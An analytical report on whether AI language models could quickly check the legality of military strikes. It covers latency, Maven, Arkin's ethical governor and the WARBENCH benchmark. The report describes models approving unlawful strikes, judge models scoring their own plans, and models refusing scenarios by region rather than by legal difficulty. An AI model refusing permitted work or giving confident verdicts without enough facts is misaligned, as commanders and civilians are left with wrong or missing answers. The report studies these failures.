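RAND's other study was about Raqqa. The vast majority of air strikes there were dynamic, according to Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*, and fighters on the ground often called them in with little time to reduce the risk to civilians. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports two other causes of civilian harm from the study: civilians could not get out of the city, and the United States had too few ground troops to learn where they were sheltering. An extra hour for every strike would not have let those civilians leave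 or given pilots more people on the ground to ask.

### How much of the difference is haste?

Huntley reads the reviews as agreeing that mistakes are more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes. But dynamic targets also come with less intelligence and are often harder to identify, because they may be houses or cars in a city, whereas deliberate targets would be bases or tanks. The enemy creates some of this uncertainty. Schmitt and Schauss point out that weaker armed groups have learned to make themselves harder to target by blending in with civilians and fighting close to them.

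None of these reviews compares strikes that had similar targets, locations and intelligence but differed in how long the staff had to decide, so none is a fair test of time pressure. The label "unplanned" is also a poor measure of how long the staff had. On 4 March 2007, insurgents fired a rocket at a US outpost in Kapisa province, Afghanistan, and pilots saw two armed men enter a compound. Troops at the outpost fired mortars for an hour before an aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the main house, killing nine civilians. A relative said US troops had searched that house the day before and seen women and children in it. If so, US forces had an hour to decide and already knew the decisive fact, but whoever approved the bombs either did not receive it or was not swayed by it.

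Attempts to slow forces down offer better evidence, since they change the pace while the war and the enemy stay broadly the same. In the summer of 2007, the United States and NATO told their forces in Afghanistan to delay attacks where civilians might be harmed, and not to call for an immediate air strike every time they made contact with the enemy. Air strikes killed 49 civilians in the last five months of that year, far fewer than in the earlier months, although the tonnage of bombs rose. Human Rights Watch could not be certain that the new rules caused the drop, because the fighting had also moved to thinly populated mountains. Civilian deaths from air strikes rose again in the first seven months of 2008, to 119.

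A more determined effort began in 2009. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that mistaken identity was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, often when troops acted in self-defence because they thought they saw hostile intent. In one case, similar to that of the digging man, an air strike hit people beside a road who turned out to be harmless. Commanders began to insist that troops show "tactical patience" by holding off and continuing to watch when they safely could. Civilian casualties caused by the NATO-led force fell, with no apparent harm to the mission or the troops' safety.

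This is encouraging and suggests that much of the earlier hurry was unnecessary. But it does not isolate the effect of time, because the same commanders also changed training and the rules on using force. The baseline is also weak, since reliable casualty figures for Afghanistan start only in 2009.

One investigation did name time as the main cause. On 1 April 2018, a US strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia. A year later, U.S. Africa Command admitted that the strike had killed two civilians and four people the command described as al-Shabaab militants. The civilians were a woman and a child, according to the military's own investigation, which The Intercept obtained and Pulitzer Center (2023) describes. The analysts on duty had disagreed about how many people got into the vehicle. They settled on a number, agreed that all the passengers were men, and did not tell the commander that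 they had disagreed.

The investigating officer considered time the biggest difference between the duty team and the analysts who later found the mistake. The later group could go over the video methodically and repeatedly, while the duty team felt pressure to pass on its count as fast as possible. But the later group also had decades of combined experience and software that the duty team lacked. Other analysts who reviewed the video after the strike, with no deadline, still missed the woman and the child, so extra time was not enough without skilled analysts.

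### What experiments show

Psychologists call the basic effect of hurry the speed-accuracy trade-off. In a standard model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in the 1970s, a person choosing between two answers collects noisy evidence. Each glance pushes the running total towards one answer or the other, and the person responds when it reaches a threshold. In a simple version of the model, the chance of a wrong answer is

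1 / (1 + e^(2ka))

where *k* measures how informative the evidence is and *a* is the height of the threshold. A hurried person lowers the threshold. When *ka* is 0.5, the answer is wrong 27% of the time. Doubling the threshold takes about three times as long and cuts the errors to 12%. Doubling it again takes another two and a half times as long and cuts them to 2%. The first extra moments are therefore the most valuable, and poor evidence (a low *k*) produces errors even at a leisurely pace.

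In the model, waiting doesn't help an observer who has misunderstood the situation, because each glance tends to count towards the wrong answer. More time only makes the observer surer of the mistake. Such an observer is wrong 88% of the time at the threshold that gave 12% errors, and 98% of the time at the higher one.

Experiments on recognising threats are consistent with this. Keith Payne (2001) showed students a face for a fraction of a second and then a picture of a gun or a tool. Students who could answer at their own pace seldom confused the two. When they had to answer within half a second, they made many more errors and were more likely to call a tool a gun after seeing a Black face than after a white one. Haste gave the students' expectations more influence over their errors. However, pressing a key within half a second is very different from making a decision in a strike cell with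 several analysts and a video feed.

Studies of experienced people suggest that they can judge well in a hurry. Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s about decisions they had made at fires, often within a minute. The commanders rarely compared options. They recognised a familiar kind of fire, thought of an action that usually worked, and imagined carrying it out to check whether it would work this time. In an experiment with US Navy trainees, Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas (1997) taught some participants to examine all the information in a fixed order and others to scan it quickly and selectively. The quick scanners were better at identifying contacts on a simulated radar screen, so a thorough procedure can be the wrong one when there are many contacts and little time.

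Whether this applies to air strikes depends on how the expertise develops. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is trustworthy only when the situation has regular patterns and people have been able to learn them from prompt feedback. A fire commander soon sees whether the fire is going out, but people who approve strikes often get no such feedback, as the two dissenters on the Joint Staff study pointed out. A senior US official told Human Rights Watch that damage assessment in Iraq in 2003 could not keep up with the pace of operations, which helps explain why forces launched 50 failed leadership strikes without stopping to reconsider. An analyst can therefore gain years of experience and confidence while learning little about how often the identifications were wrong.

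Research on moral judgment is less consistent. Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig (2011) found that people under time pressure were more likely to reject harming one person to save several. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States on similar dilemmas and found no effect of time pressure. The larger study deserves more weight, but participants in both studies were given all the facts and told for certain what each choice would lead to, while a commander judging proportionality has to estimate the facts and the outcomes.

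Time pressure also appears to make people rely more on machines. Stephen Rice and colleagues (2008) had participants search aerial photographs for tanks with the help of an automated aid. Those with less time relied on the aid more, which helped them because it was usually right but would do harm wherever it was wrong. Hurried commanders, who most need a machine legality check to be accurate, are therefore also the least likely to question a wrong answer.

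None of these experiments tested military lawyers. No published study appears to have given legal advisers the same proposed strikes with different amounts of time and compared their answers, although one would be fairly cheap to run. Until someone runs one, claims about how fast a lawyer can give sound advice will rest on interviews and on studies of other people doing other tasks.

### The Vincennes: seven minutes

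On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had to assess the aircraft while directing a fight against Iranian gunboats. A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the events from the crew's accounts and the ship's data tapes. The times below are local and approximate.

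| Time | On the Vincennes | The airliner |
|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | Radar detects an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civil traffic | Takes off for Dubai |
| 10.18–10.19 | An operator reads a civilian transponder code; the crew begins radio warnings | Climbs along a civil air route |
| 10.20 | An operator reports a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the label "F-14" spreads through the control room | Still transmits only its civilian code |
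| 10.21 | Rogers tells headquarters he intends to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; a gun jams and the ship turns hard | Keeps climbing |
| 10.22–10.23 | Rogers lets the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark; warnings go unanswered; crew members report that it is descending | Keeps climbing |
| 10.24 | Rogers gives permission to fire, and the crew launches two missiles | Is hit at about 13,500 feet |

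Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded that the short time played a significant part, because it left Rogers very little opportunity to check what his crew was telling him. An extra minute might have let somebody read the altitude again, but it would also have brought a real attacker closer. The crew knew how dangerous that could be, because a year earlier two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the US frigate Stark, which had not fired in its own defence.

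But the ship's systems had recorded the correct altitude. According to Fogarty, once crew members had heard "F-14", some of them unconsciously distorted the data to fit, an error the investigation called "scenario fulfillment". One officer did call out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. The captain of the Sides, a US frigate nearby, followed the same aircraft at the same time and judged that it was not a threat. His task was different because his ship was not in a gun battle, but a correct judgment was possible in the time available. On the Vincennes, the shortage of time and the early mistake made each other worse, since the crew decided the aircraft was an F-14 within three minutes of take-off and then had only four minutes to correct the mistake.

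### Kabul: eight hours

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 came after a much longer wait. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. Drones followed one such car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation and spent the day driving colleagues and collecting water in plastic containers. The people watching mistook the containers for explosives. When Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of his home, US forces fired in what they classed as self-defence. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

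Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed errors in execution, communication breakdowns, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A white Corolla is one of the most common cars in Kabul, but after analysts had connected this one to the expected attack, they saw each ordinary stop as another step in the plot. This is the case in the model where every glance counts towards the wrong answer, which explains why eight hours of watching helped so little.

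General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, nevertheless partly blamed a lack of time. He argued that the strike cell, facing an imminent threat, could not study the driver's routine at length, as it would have for a planned strike. His argument has some merit. Several days of watching would probably have revealed an aid worker's commute, and analysts could have looked up the addresses he visited. Time was also short at the end. The video showed a child at the compound about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought that anyone not looking for a child could easily have missed it.

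The problems in the last two minutes and in the eight hours before them need different remedies. A longer pause before firing would have given the team another chance to notice the child. To correct the belief about the car, someone who had not already accepted the team's explanation had to look at the evidence. Said recommended assigning people in the strike cell to challenge its assumptions.

A machine legality check could do part of that job quickly, but only if it received the evidence itself. A system told that an F-14 was descending towards the Vincennes, or that a man in Kabul was loading explosives, would have treated the crew's mistake as fact.

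## How long does a machine legality check take?

A leading AI language model can take from about ten seconds to more than ten minutes to judge a proposed strike, depending on how much reasoning its operators allow. Someone then needs about a minute to read the answer. If the target file lacks an important fact, finding that fact can take longer than everything else combined.

### Adding up the parts

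The latency of a check is the time from the moment it could begin to the moment someone can act on its answer. It has six parts:

T = F + Q + I/r + R/s + A/s + H

*F* is the time staff need to gather the facts. *Q* is the time the request spends crossing the network and waiting for a free computer, which grows when many units send requests at once. The model then reads an input of *I* tokens at *r* tokens per second. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 400 tokens make about 300 English words. Most current models write *R* tokens of reasoning at *s* tokens per second before they answer. The model writes its answer of *A* tokens at the same speed. *H* is the time a person takes to read the answer and act on it.

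Models read much faster than they write. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, explains that a model can process input tokens in parallel but has to produce output tokens one at a time.

The middle column below is illustrative. The last column uses measured speeds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both columns assume that the file is complete, so *F* is zero.

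| Part | Illustrative example | With GPT-6 Astra's speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, and reading a 20,000-token target file | 2 s (10,000 tokens a second, no queue) | 1.9 s |
| Writing 2,000 reasoning tokens | 20 s (100 a second) | 32 s (62 a second) |
| Writing a 400-token answer | 4 s | 6.5 s |
| A person reading its 300 words at 240 words a minute | 75 s | 75 s |
| Total | 101 s | About 116 s |

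The 1.9 seconds comes from a curve that Epoch AI fitted to its measurements. The time in seconds is about 1.48 + 20.5*x* + 11.6*x*², where *x* is the length of the input in millions of tokens. The 1.9 seconds is an extrapolation, since Epoch AI's tests started at about 50,000 tokens. Most of it is a fixed delay, so halving the file would save only about 0.2 seconds. Reading time matters more for very long files. A related model, GPT-6 Sol, takes about 17 seconds for an input of 850,000 tokens, or well over a thousand pages.

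The speed of 62 tokens a second is from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* and is for GPT-6 Astra at its "high" reasoning setting. The company's newer figures are lower, at 45 to 49 tokens a second, because it changed its method on 3 November 2026. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the published speed now includes the wait before the first token. The formula counts that wait separately, so it needs the older kind of figure.

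The number of reasoning tokens varies far more than the speed. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports an average wait of 3.1 seconds before the answer begins at the lowest reasoning setting, 5.9 at medium, 37 at high, 97 at the next level and 200 at the maximum. Writing and reading the answer would add about 82 seconds in each case, so the total runs from 85 seconds to almost five minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 644 seconds to begin its answer at its maximum setting. These waits are for general test questions, and a legal question might need more or less reasoning.

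At GPT-6 Astra's speed, the machine takes longer than the reader once it writes more than about 4,100 reasoning tokens. Below that, a faster model saves little time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises up to 2.5 times the normal speed at double the price. An equal speed-up in the illustrative example would cut the total from 101 seconds to 87. Some models are much faster. K2 Horizon 375B writes 681 tokens a second and would produce all 2,400 tokens in under four seconds, but it scores 18 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, against 55 for GPT-6 Astra at its high setting.

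A shorter answer saves more time. Forty words take ten seconds to read, but they give the commander less to check. Showing the text as the model writes it helps a little, because the commander can start reading immediately and the model writes much faster than they read. The 75 seconds covers only reading, and a commander who is surprised by the answer will also want to discuss it with the legal adviser.

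The sum also assumes that the model answers in a single step. If it has to search a database, read the result and search again, most of the machine delays in the sum recur at each step. GPT-6 Astra takes between 3.1 and 19.2 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's index, which includes long coding and office tasks. A legality check would therefore probably take minutes if the model had to assemble the file itself.

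The formula may need changing if models stop writing out all their reasoning. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TYLER*, trained small models to do part of their reasoning as internal calculations that never become text. Those calculations also take time, but a count of written tokens would not include them.

### When a check delays nothing

A check delays the strike only if something else has to wait for it. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is called the critical path, and it determines the earliest moment of attack. If the check runs while an aircraft flies to the point where it can release a bomb, the added delay is

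max(0, T − W)

where *W* is the length of the flight. Suppose the flight takes three minutes. The 116-second check in the table then adds nothing, while one at GPT-6 Astra's maximum setting would hold up the attack by about 100 seconds. Making the 116-second check faster would not bring the strike forward at all. Staff would do better to spend the spare minute on another look at the target.

Each part of the check can start only when its inputs exist. A model could examine the evidence of identity as soon as operators have fixed the target's position, but it can't judge proportionality until staff have chosen a weapon and estimated the collateral damage. It would make sense to run the check in two stages, with only the second waiting for the estimate, and to repeat the second stage if the weapon changed. In a self-defence strike, the check may have almost no other steps to run alongside.

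How long the answer remains useful depends on the weapon. Until release, a commander can withdraw the order as long as the message reaches the crew. Nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing or, generally, a satellite-guided bomb after release. A crew guiding a bomb with a laser can often move the laser spot to open ground, and controllers can redirect newer Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Some legal precautions apply during this period. The US Law of War Manual's list, which Ezekannagha quotes in a second article for the Lieber Institute, includes steps taken during an attack to confirm that the person or object is the intended target.

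Once a weapon has been released, however, there is very little time for a check. Suppose a laser-guided bomb falls for 40 seconds and the crew must start steering it away at least ten seconds before impact. If the check starts at release, the model in the illustrative example finishes its answer after 26 seconds, which leaves four seconds for a person to read it and react. At GPT-6 Astra's speed, the answer would arrive at about the moment of impact. A check at this stage would have to skip most of the reasoning and return a single word, such as "stop". Its role would also change, because the strike would no longer need a "lawful" answer to go ahead.

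### Facts that nobody has collected

Some precautions take time that a faster model cannot shorten. The Manual's other precautions include reviewing how reliable the information is, comparing the location with the no-strike list, reviewing old approvals when circumstances change, and gathering more information, for example by pointing a sensor at the target. Software can compare a location with a list almost instantly, but another sensor pass takes as long as the aircraft needs to come round again. A call to a partner force depends on reaching someone who knows the area, and finding out who is inside a building may require hours of watching the door.

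If the file on the missile launcher beside the row of houses contains nothing about the residents, a quick check run as soon as the launcher appeared could reveal the gap. Staff could then send the drone over the houses several minutes earlier than if a lawyer noticed the gap at the end. The flight would take just as long, but more of it would overlap with other work.

Software can save a lot of time when the facts already exist but are scattered. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Maven Smart System, the platform that came out of the project, puts drone video, satellite images, signals intelligence and documents on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding it from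 179 data sources.

The Pentagon has claimed a similar time saving in validating information about civilians. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant and a "civilian environment layer" for Maven reportedly cut validation time by 97%, which would turn an hour into less than two minutes. Shoker and Dorsey object in *Testing the Limits* that nobody has independently verified the claim and that saving time does not show the information was any better. Even if the figure is right, it covers only validation, and someone would still need to observe any building that nobody had yet observed.

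The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people, shows the danger of relying on outdated information. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), preliminary findings were that the building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed the change. A model given the old record would have had good reason to treat the school as part of the base, and a faster model would have made the same mistake sooner. To catch the error, somebody had to compare the record with newer images.

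That comparison would not necessarily have delayed the strike, because the building was a fixed target and staff could have checked it long before the war. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes an internal requirement to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. A former analyst at the agency alleges that records went years without review and that senior staff accepted this. A simple program without a language model could flag every overdue record in seconds, but analysts would take far longer to clear the flags.

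### Models in the field

Poor communications add to *Q* and can make a distant model useless. Amazon Web Services hosts Maven Smart System, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, so a unit in the field may depend on a distant data centre. A 20,000-token file, roughly 80,000 characters of plain text, takes about 67 seconds to send over a slow military radio link carrying 9,600 bits a second. Images would take much longer. If the enemy is jamming the link, the file may not arrive at all.

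A model on a laptop or in a vehicle doesn't need a radio link but writes more slowly. To produce each token, the computer must read the model's active parameters, the numbers that make up the model, from memory. A model with 27 billion parameters, for instance, takes up about 13.5 gigabytes when each parameter is compressed to half a byte. If the laptop's memory can deliver 270 gigabytes a second, the model can write at most 20 tokens a second. It would need at least two minutes to write the 2,400 tokens in the example, plus time to read the file. GPT-6 Astra would need about 41 seconds, or 108 including the radio transmission. On these assumptions, the distant model is still slightly faster over a very slow link, and the local one is faster only when the link is worse than that or fails.

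The local model would also be less capable. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best score for Qwen3.8 27B, a model of about that size, is 20. Running the model locally does not supply new information either. When the link fails, the drone video and updates to the no-strike list may stop too, and the legal adviser in the operations centre can no longer be reached. A local model could still compare an order with stored rules and the last copy of the list, but it should show how old that copy is.

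All the speeds for named models come from commercial services. CSIS notes that classified networks severely limit which models are available, and the hardware and the number of users there may be quite different, so the military's own checks could be faster or slower.

### What language models already do in targeting

Language models are already part of US targeting, but there is no solid public evidence of one that reviews the legality of strikes. The best-documented system is Maven Smart System. NATO acquired a version in 2025, according to *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (Chatham House, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. At 75 seconds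 each, one person would need almost 21 hours just to read the legal answers for 1,000 targets.

Much of the AI in Maven is not a language model. Computer-vision software marks possible targets in satellite and drone images, and a separate algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. RUSI says the platform also has AI-enabled tools for estimating collateral damage, but does not attribute them to language models.

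The language models let analysts query all this data in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also help interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. Documents from Palantir, which builds the platform, describe tools for analysing files that users upload. They also mention a library, run with a language model, of policies on sharing intelligence with foreign partners. This is the closest documented task to legal work, but it helps determine who may see a document, not whether a strike is lawful.

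Accounts conflict on whether language models choose targets. Defense One describes Anthropic's Claude as an interface that helps coordinate Maven's other components and does not directly recommend targets. Responsible Statecraft cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven, powered by Claude, proposed hundreds of targets in Iran, ranked them and supplied coordinates. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several sources familiar with US operations who said tools like Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, xAI's model, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets struck within 96 hours.

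Some of this conflict may come from how Maven works. An analyst who asks Claude for targets could receive a list that other software compiled, and observers could reasonably say that either one selected the targets. But several reports describe a larger role for language models in selection than Defense One does, so it seems likely that the models at least help determine which targets people look at.

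The evidence for legal review is much weaker. Noon Post claims that the system uses automated reasoning to provide a "preliminary legal justification" for a strike. None of the more detailed accounts confirms this, and legality review is not among the six baseline capabilities that CSIS lists from Palantir's documents, although that list is not exhaustive. Writing justifications would also differ from checking legality, because a check must be able to find a strike unlawful. A 2024 US government release described Maven as helping the chain of command approve strikes, but software can pass a request to the right officer without assessing whether the strike is legal. In Defense One's outline of the planning process, a human lawyer still advises the commander after staff have matched weapons to targets.

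Proposals go somewhat further. Ezekannagha expects targeting systems to contain no-strike lists, settings for collateral damage estimates and limits drawn from the rules of engagement, and recommends that armies specify who may change these. Ezekannagha sees the greatest legal risk when a commander accepts a recommendation in which the proportionality judgment appears to have been made already. RUSI considers the possibility of automated proportionality assessments and wants the senior people responsible to understand how accurate such assessments are. Neither describes a language model that reads a whole target file and judges the strike.

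Such a tool could exist without the public knowing. Maven Logic, one of the Palantir products that CSIS describes, lets users build and release their own functions that use a language model, without writing code. A legal adviser with access to it could probably build a rough legality check in an afternoon.

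## Can a check that takes seconds be reliable?

A check that takes seconds can be reliable when the answer is written in the order, the target file or a stored list. It is much less reliable when the answer has to be worked out, as it usually does for proportionality. A fast check can still save time by deciding the clear cases and passing the rest to a slower check, but this works only if the fast check's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

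Four kinds of software are fast enough: fixed rules, small classifiers, models that score a set of options in one pass, and language models in fast mode, which write little or no reasoning before answering.

### Fixed rules and the ethical governor

The simplest check compares the target's position with the no-strike list, the boundaries of the operation and any minimum distances in the rules of engagement. It finishes in a fraction of a second, gives the same answer every time and can show which rule a strike would break. But it covers only what somebody has entered, so it will miss a clinic that opened last week if nobody has added it to the list.

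Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to extend this approach to the whole decision to fire. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a program that sits between an armed drone's control software and its weapons and can block a shot. By the general account, which *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) repeats, it was the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The prototype ran only in simulation, in four steps:

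1. Software turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. The governor compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the mission's rules of engagement. A single match blocks the shot.
3. It looks for an instruction in the rules of engagement that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, it also holds fire.
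4. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least harm. If a table rates that harm as too great for the target's importance, it tries a weaker weapon.

In one test, the simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a point where releasing a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, and allowed the attack even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

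The governor assesses proportionality using only this table, which has five levels of military necessity and four of collateral damage. The table forbids any collateral damage at the lowest level of necessity and permits all four levels at the highest, so no harm counts as excessive if the target is important enough. Arkin and colleagues describe the values as hypothetical, but even with better values, somebody would still have to judge how much a particular target matters. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inferences that proportionality requires.

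The prototype's rules are also stricter than the law in places. It rejects any target close to a cultural landmark, whereas the law generally treats damage to a neighbouring building as harm to weigh against the military advantage.

The check is weakest at its first step, identifying the target. Arkin's team assumed that other software would identify targets accurately and attach a certainty score, and that the governor would block fire if the score fell below a set threshold. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that something has to classify the people in view before any coded rule applies, and that this is very hard even for humans when fighters wear no uniforms. If the software mislabels a civilian as a fighter, the rules that protect civilians will not be applied to that person.

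### Small classifiers and one-pass models

Developers train a classifier on labelled examples until it can sort new ones into the same categories. A small classifier can run on a laptop and return a result in well under a second. Because it sorts text by its resemblance to those examples, it can detect an order to kill prisoners in wording that no rule-writer foresaw. But it returns a score without a reason, and the score means little for situations unlike its examples.

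Good training examples would be hard to get, because a set built from past strikes would include undetected mistakes labelled as sound decisions.

Easy material can also make trained scorers look better than they are. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models which of two answers was better, a task on which guessing would score 50%. Skywork, a scorer with eight billion parameters, chose correctly in 94.0% of ordinary comparisons, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's 92.5%. On comparisons that required expert knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, Skywork's accuracy fell to 71.1%, while GPT-6 Astra's was 93.1%.

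A one-pass decision model needs no new training for each question. The user supplies the material, a question in plain words and the possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. TypeSafe AI launched one called Jev in September 2026, and OpenAI followed with a similar service in October. Jev typically answers short questions in about 0.13 seconds. It accepts up to 32,000 tokens of material and question together, so the 20,000-token target file in the earlier example would fit, but would probably take longer.

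Jev does well when the verdict is visible in the text. In tests by Li, Miao and colleagues, it came within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on questions such as whether a piece of evidence supported an answer. When Jev had to derive the verdict, it trailed GPT-6 Astra by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

These tests did not cover the law of war, but they suggest where a one-pass check would succeed. It would probably flag "Shoot the pilot who has bailed out" as unlawful, but to assess "Engage the parachutist" it would first have to determine from the file who the parachutist is.

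A fixed list of answers becomes a problem when the file lacks the information needed to choose one. Even when the list includes "not enough information", models rarely choose it. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave Jev 162 medical questions to which the correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev picked that answer for 10.5% of them, and GPT-6 Sol, a full language model, picked it for 8.6%. A legality check that behaved like this would usually return "lawful" or "unlawful" when the drone should have been sent back for another look.

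Reliability also depends on the threshold, the probability above which an answer counts as "yes". Researchers at the University of Bonn ran Jev on 37 datasets in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), including one that tested whether it could find unfair clauses in terms of service. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), changing the threshold raised Jev's score on that task from 0.50 to 0.75, where 1 means finding every unfair clause with no false alarms. A military user who treated anything above 50% as "yes" could therefore get much worse results than the model is capable of.

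### Language models in fast mode

A language model in fast mode can write an explanation, name the rule it applied and point out a missing fact. But if its answer begins with "lawful", the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. Asking for the relevant rules and facts first gives the model a little reasoning to base its verdict on. At GPT-6 Astra's speed of 62 tokens a second, a 60-token list of these would take about a second.

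Models that skip reasoning are also easier to sway. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family on choosing the better of two answers. In one experiment, they added a remark that 90% of people preferred a particular answer. The four-billion-parameter model's verdict stayed the same in 87% of cases without reasoning and 92% with it. In a target file, the equivalent would be a note that the whole team had already agreed.

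Even a few seconds of reasoning can make a large difference. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, answered 65% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly with reasoning turned off and 85% on its low reasoning setting. The low setting used about 440 more tokens, which would take seven seconds at 62 tokens a second. GPT-6 Astra was also on a low setting when Li, Miao and colleagues compared its results with Jev's, and it took only about two seconds per verdict. So a check with a ten-second limit can still include some reasoning.

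### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public test of language models on military legal problems. It contains 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. The models wrote a plan of action for each scenario, and the researchers scored the plans for tactical quality and compliance with the law of war.

In one scenario, the model has to reopen a besieged garrison's supply road. Rebels have seized a six-storey building that overlooks the road. Directly behind it is a maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people, and if the building collapses, it will fall on the hospital. The garrison has 18 tank shells left, a dust storm limits visibility, and some of the rebels are children.

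Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists of specific questions. Three language models then applied the checklists to each plan and decided by majority vote whether it complied. These judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models under test, so they may have favoured their own plans.

The compliance score is the percentage of applicable legal constraints that the model's plan respected. Five of the models could also reason before answering, and the researchers tested these with and without reasoning. The last column gives the reduction in violations with reasoning. For example, Claude's violation rate fell from 8.0% to 5.5%, a reduction of 31%.

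| Model | Compliance without reasoning mode | Compliance with it | Violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | Not tested | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | Not tested | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | Not tested | – |
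| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | Not tested | – |

Reasoning produced an average gain of 3.8 percentage points. It removed between a quarter and a third of the large models' violations, but only about 6% of those made by the smallest model that could reason.

Most violations probably came from overlooking a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned 90% of the constraints that applied, while Llama-3.2-3B mentioned 25%, and models that mentioned more constraints also complied more often. Reasoning gets a model to write down legal points before it decides, which helps little if it doesn't recognise them. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas with no sign that they had noticed these were protected. The leading models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. Across all the models, disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations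 and attacks on protected sites for 27%.

Citing the law did not guarantee a lawful plan, either. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan for the hospital scenario included keeping tank shells away from the building next door, but it also called for snipers to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. The researchers point out that some of these vehicles were in the courtyard shared with the hospital.

When the researchers removed 40% of the sentences in a scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and at 60% it fell to 0.52. The models tended to rely on whatever simple facts remained, such as the number of troops on each side, and did not consistently become more cautious or ask for the missing information. Contradictory reports hurt performance more, because the models often picked one version and ignored the other. These scores measure tactics and not legality, but a legality check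 would need to respond to missing or contradictory information with caution or a request for more.

GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 18.4% of the scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%. Refusals varied more with the region than with the legal difficulty. The three closed models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, while none of the nine models refused any set in the former Soviet Union. An army would have to find out beforehand which subjects its model refuses, since a refusal during a dynamic strike would leave the commander without an answer from the model.

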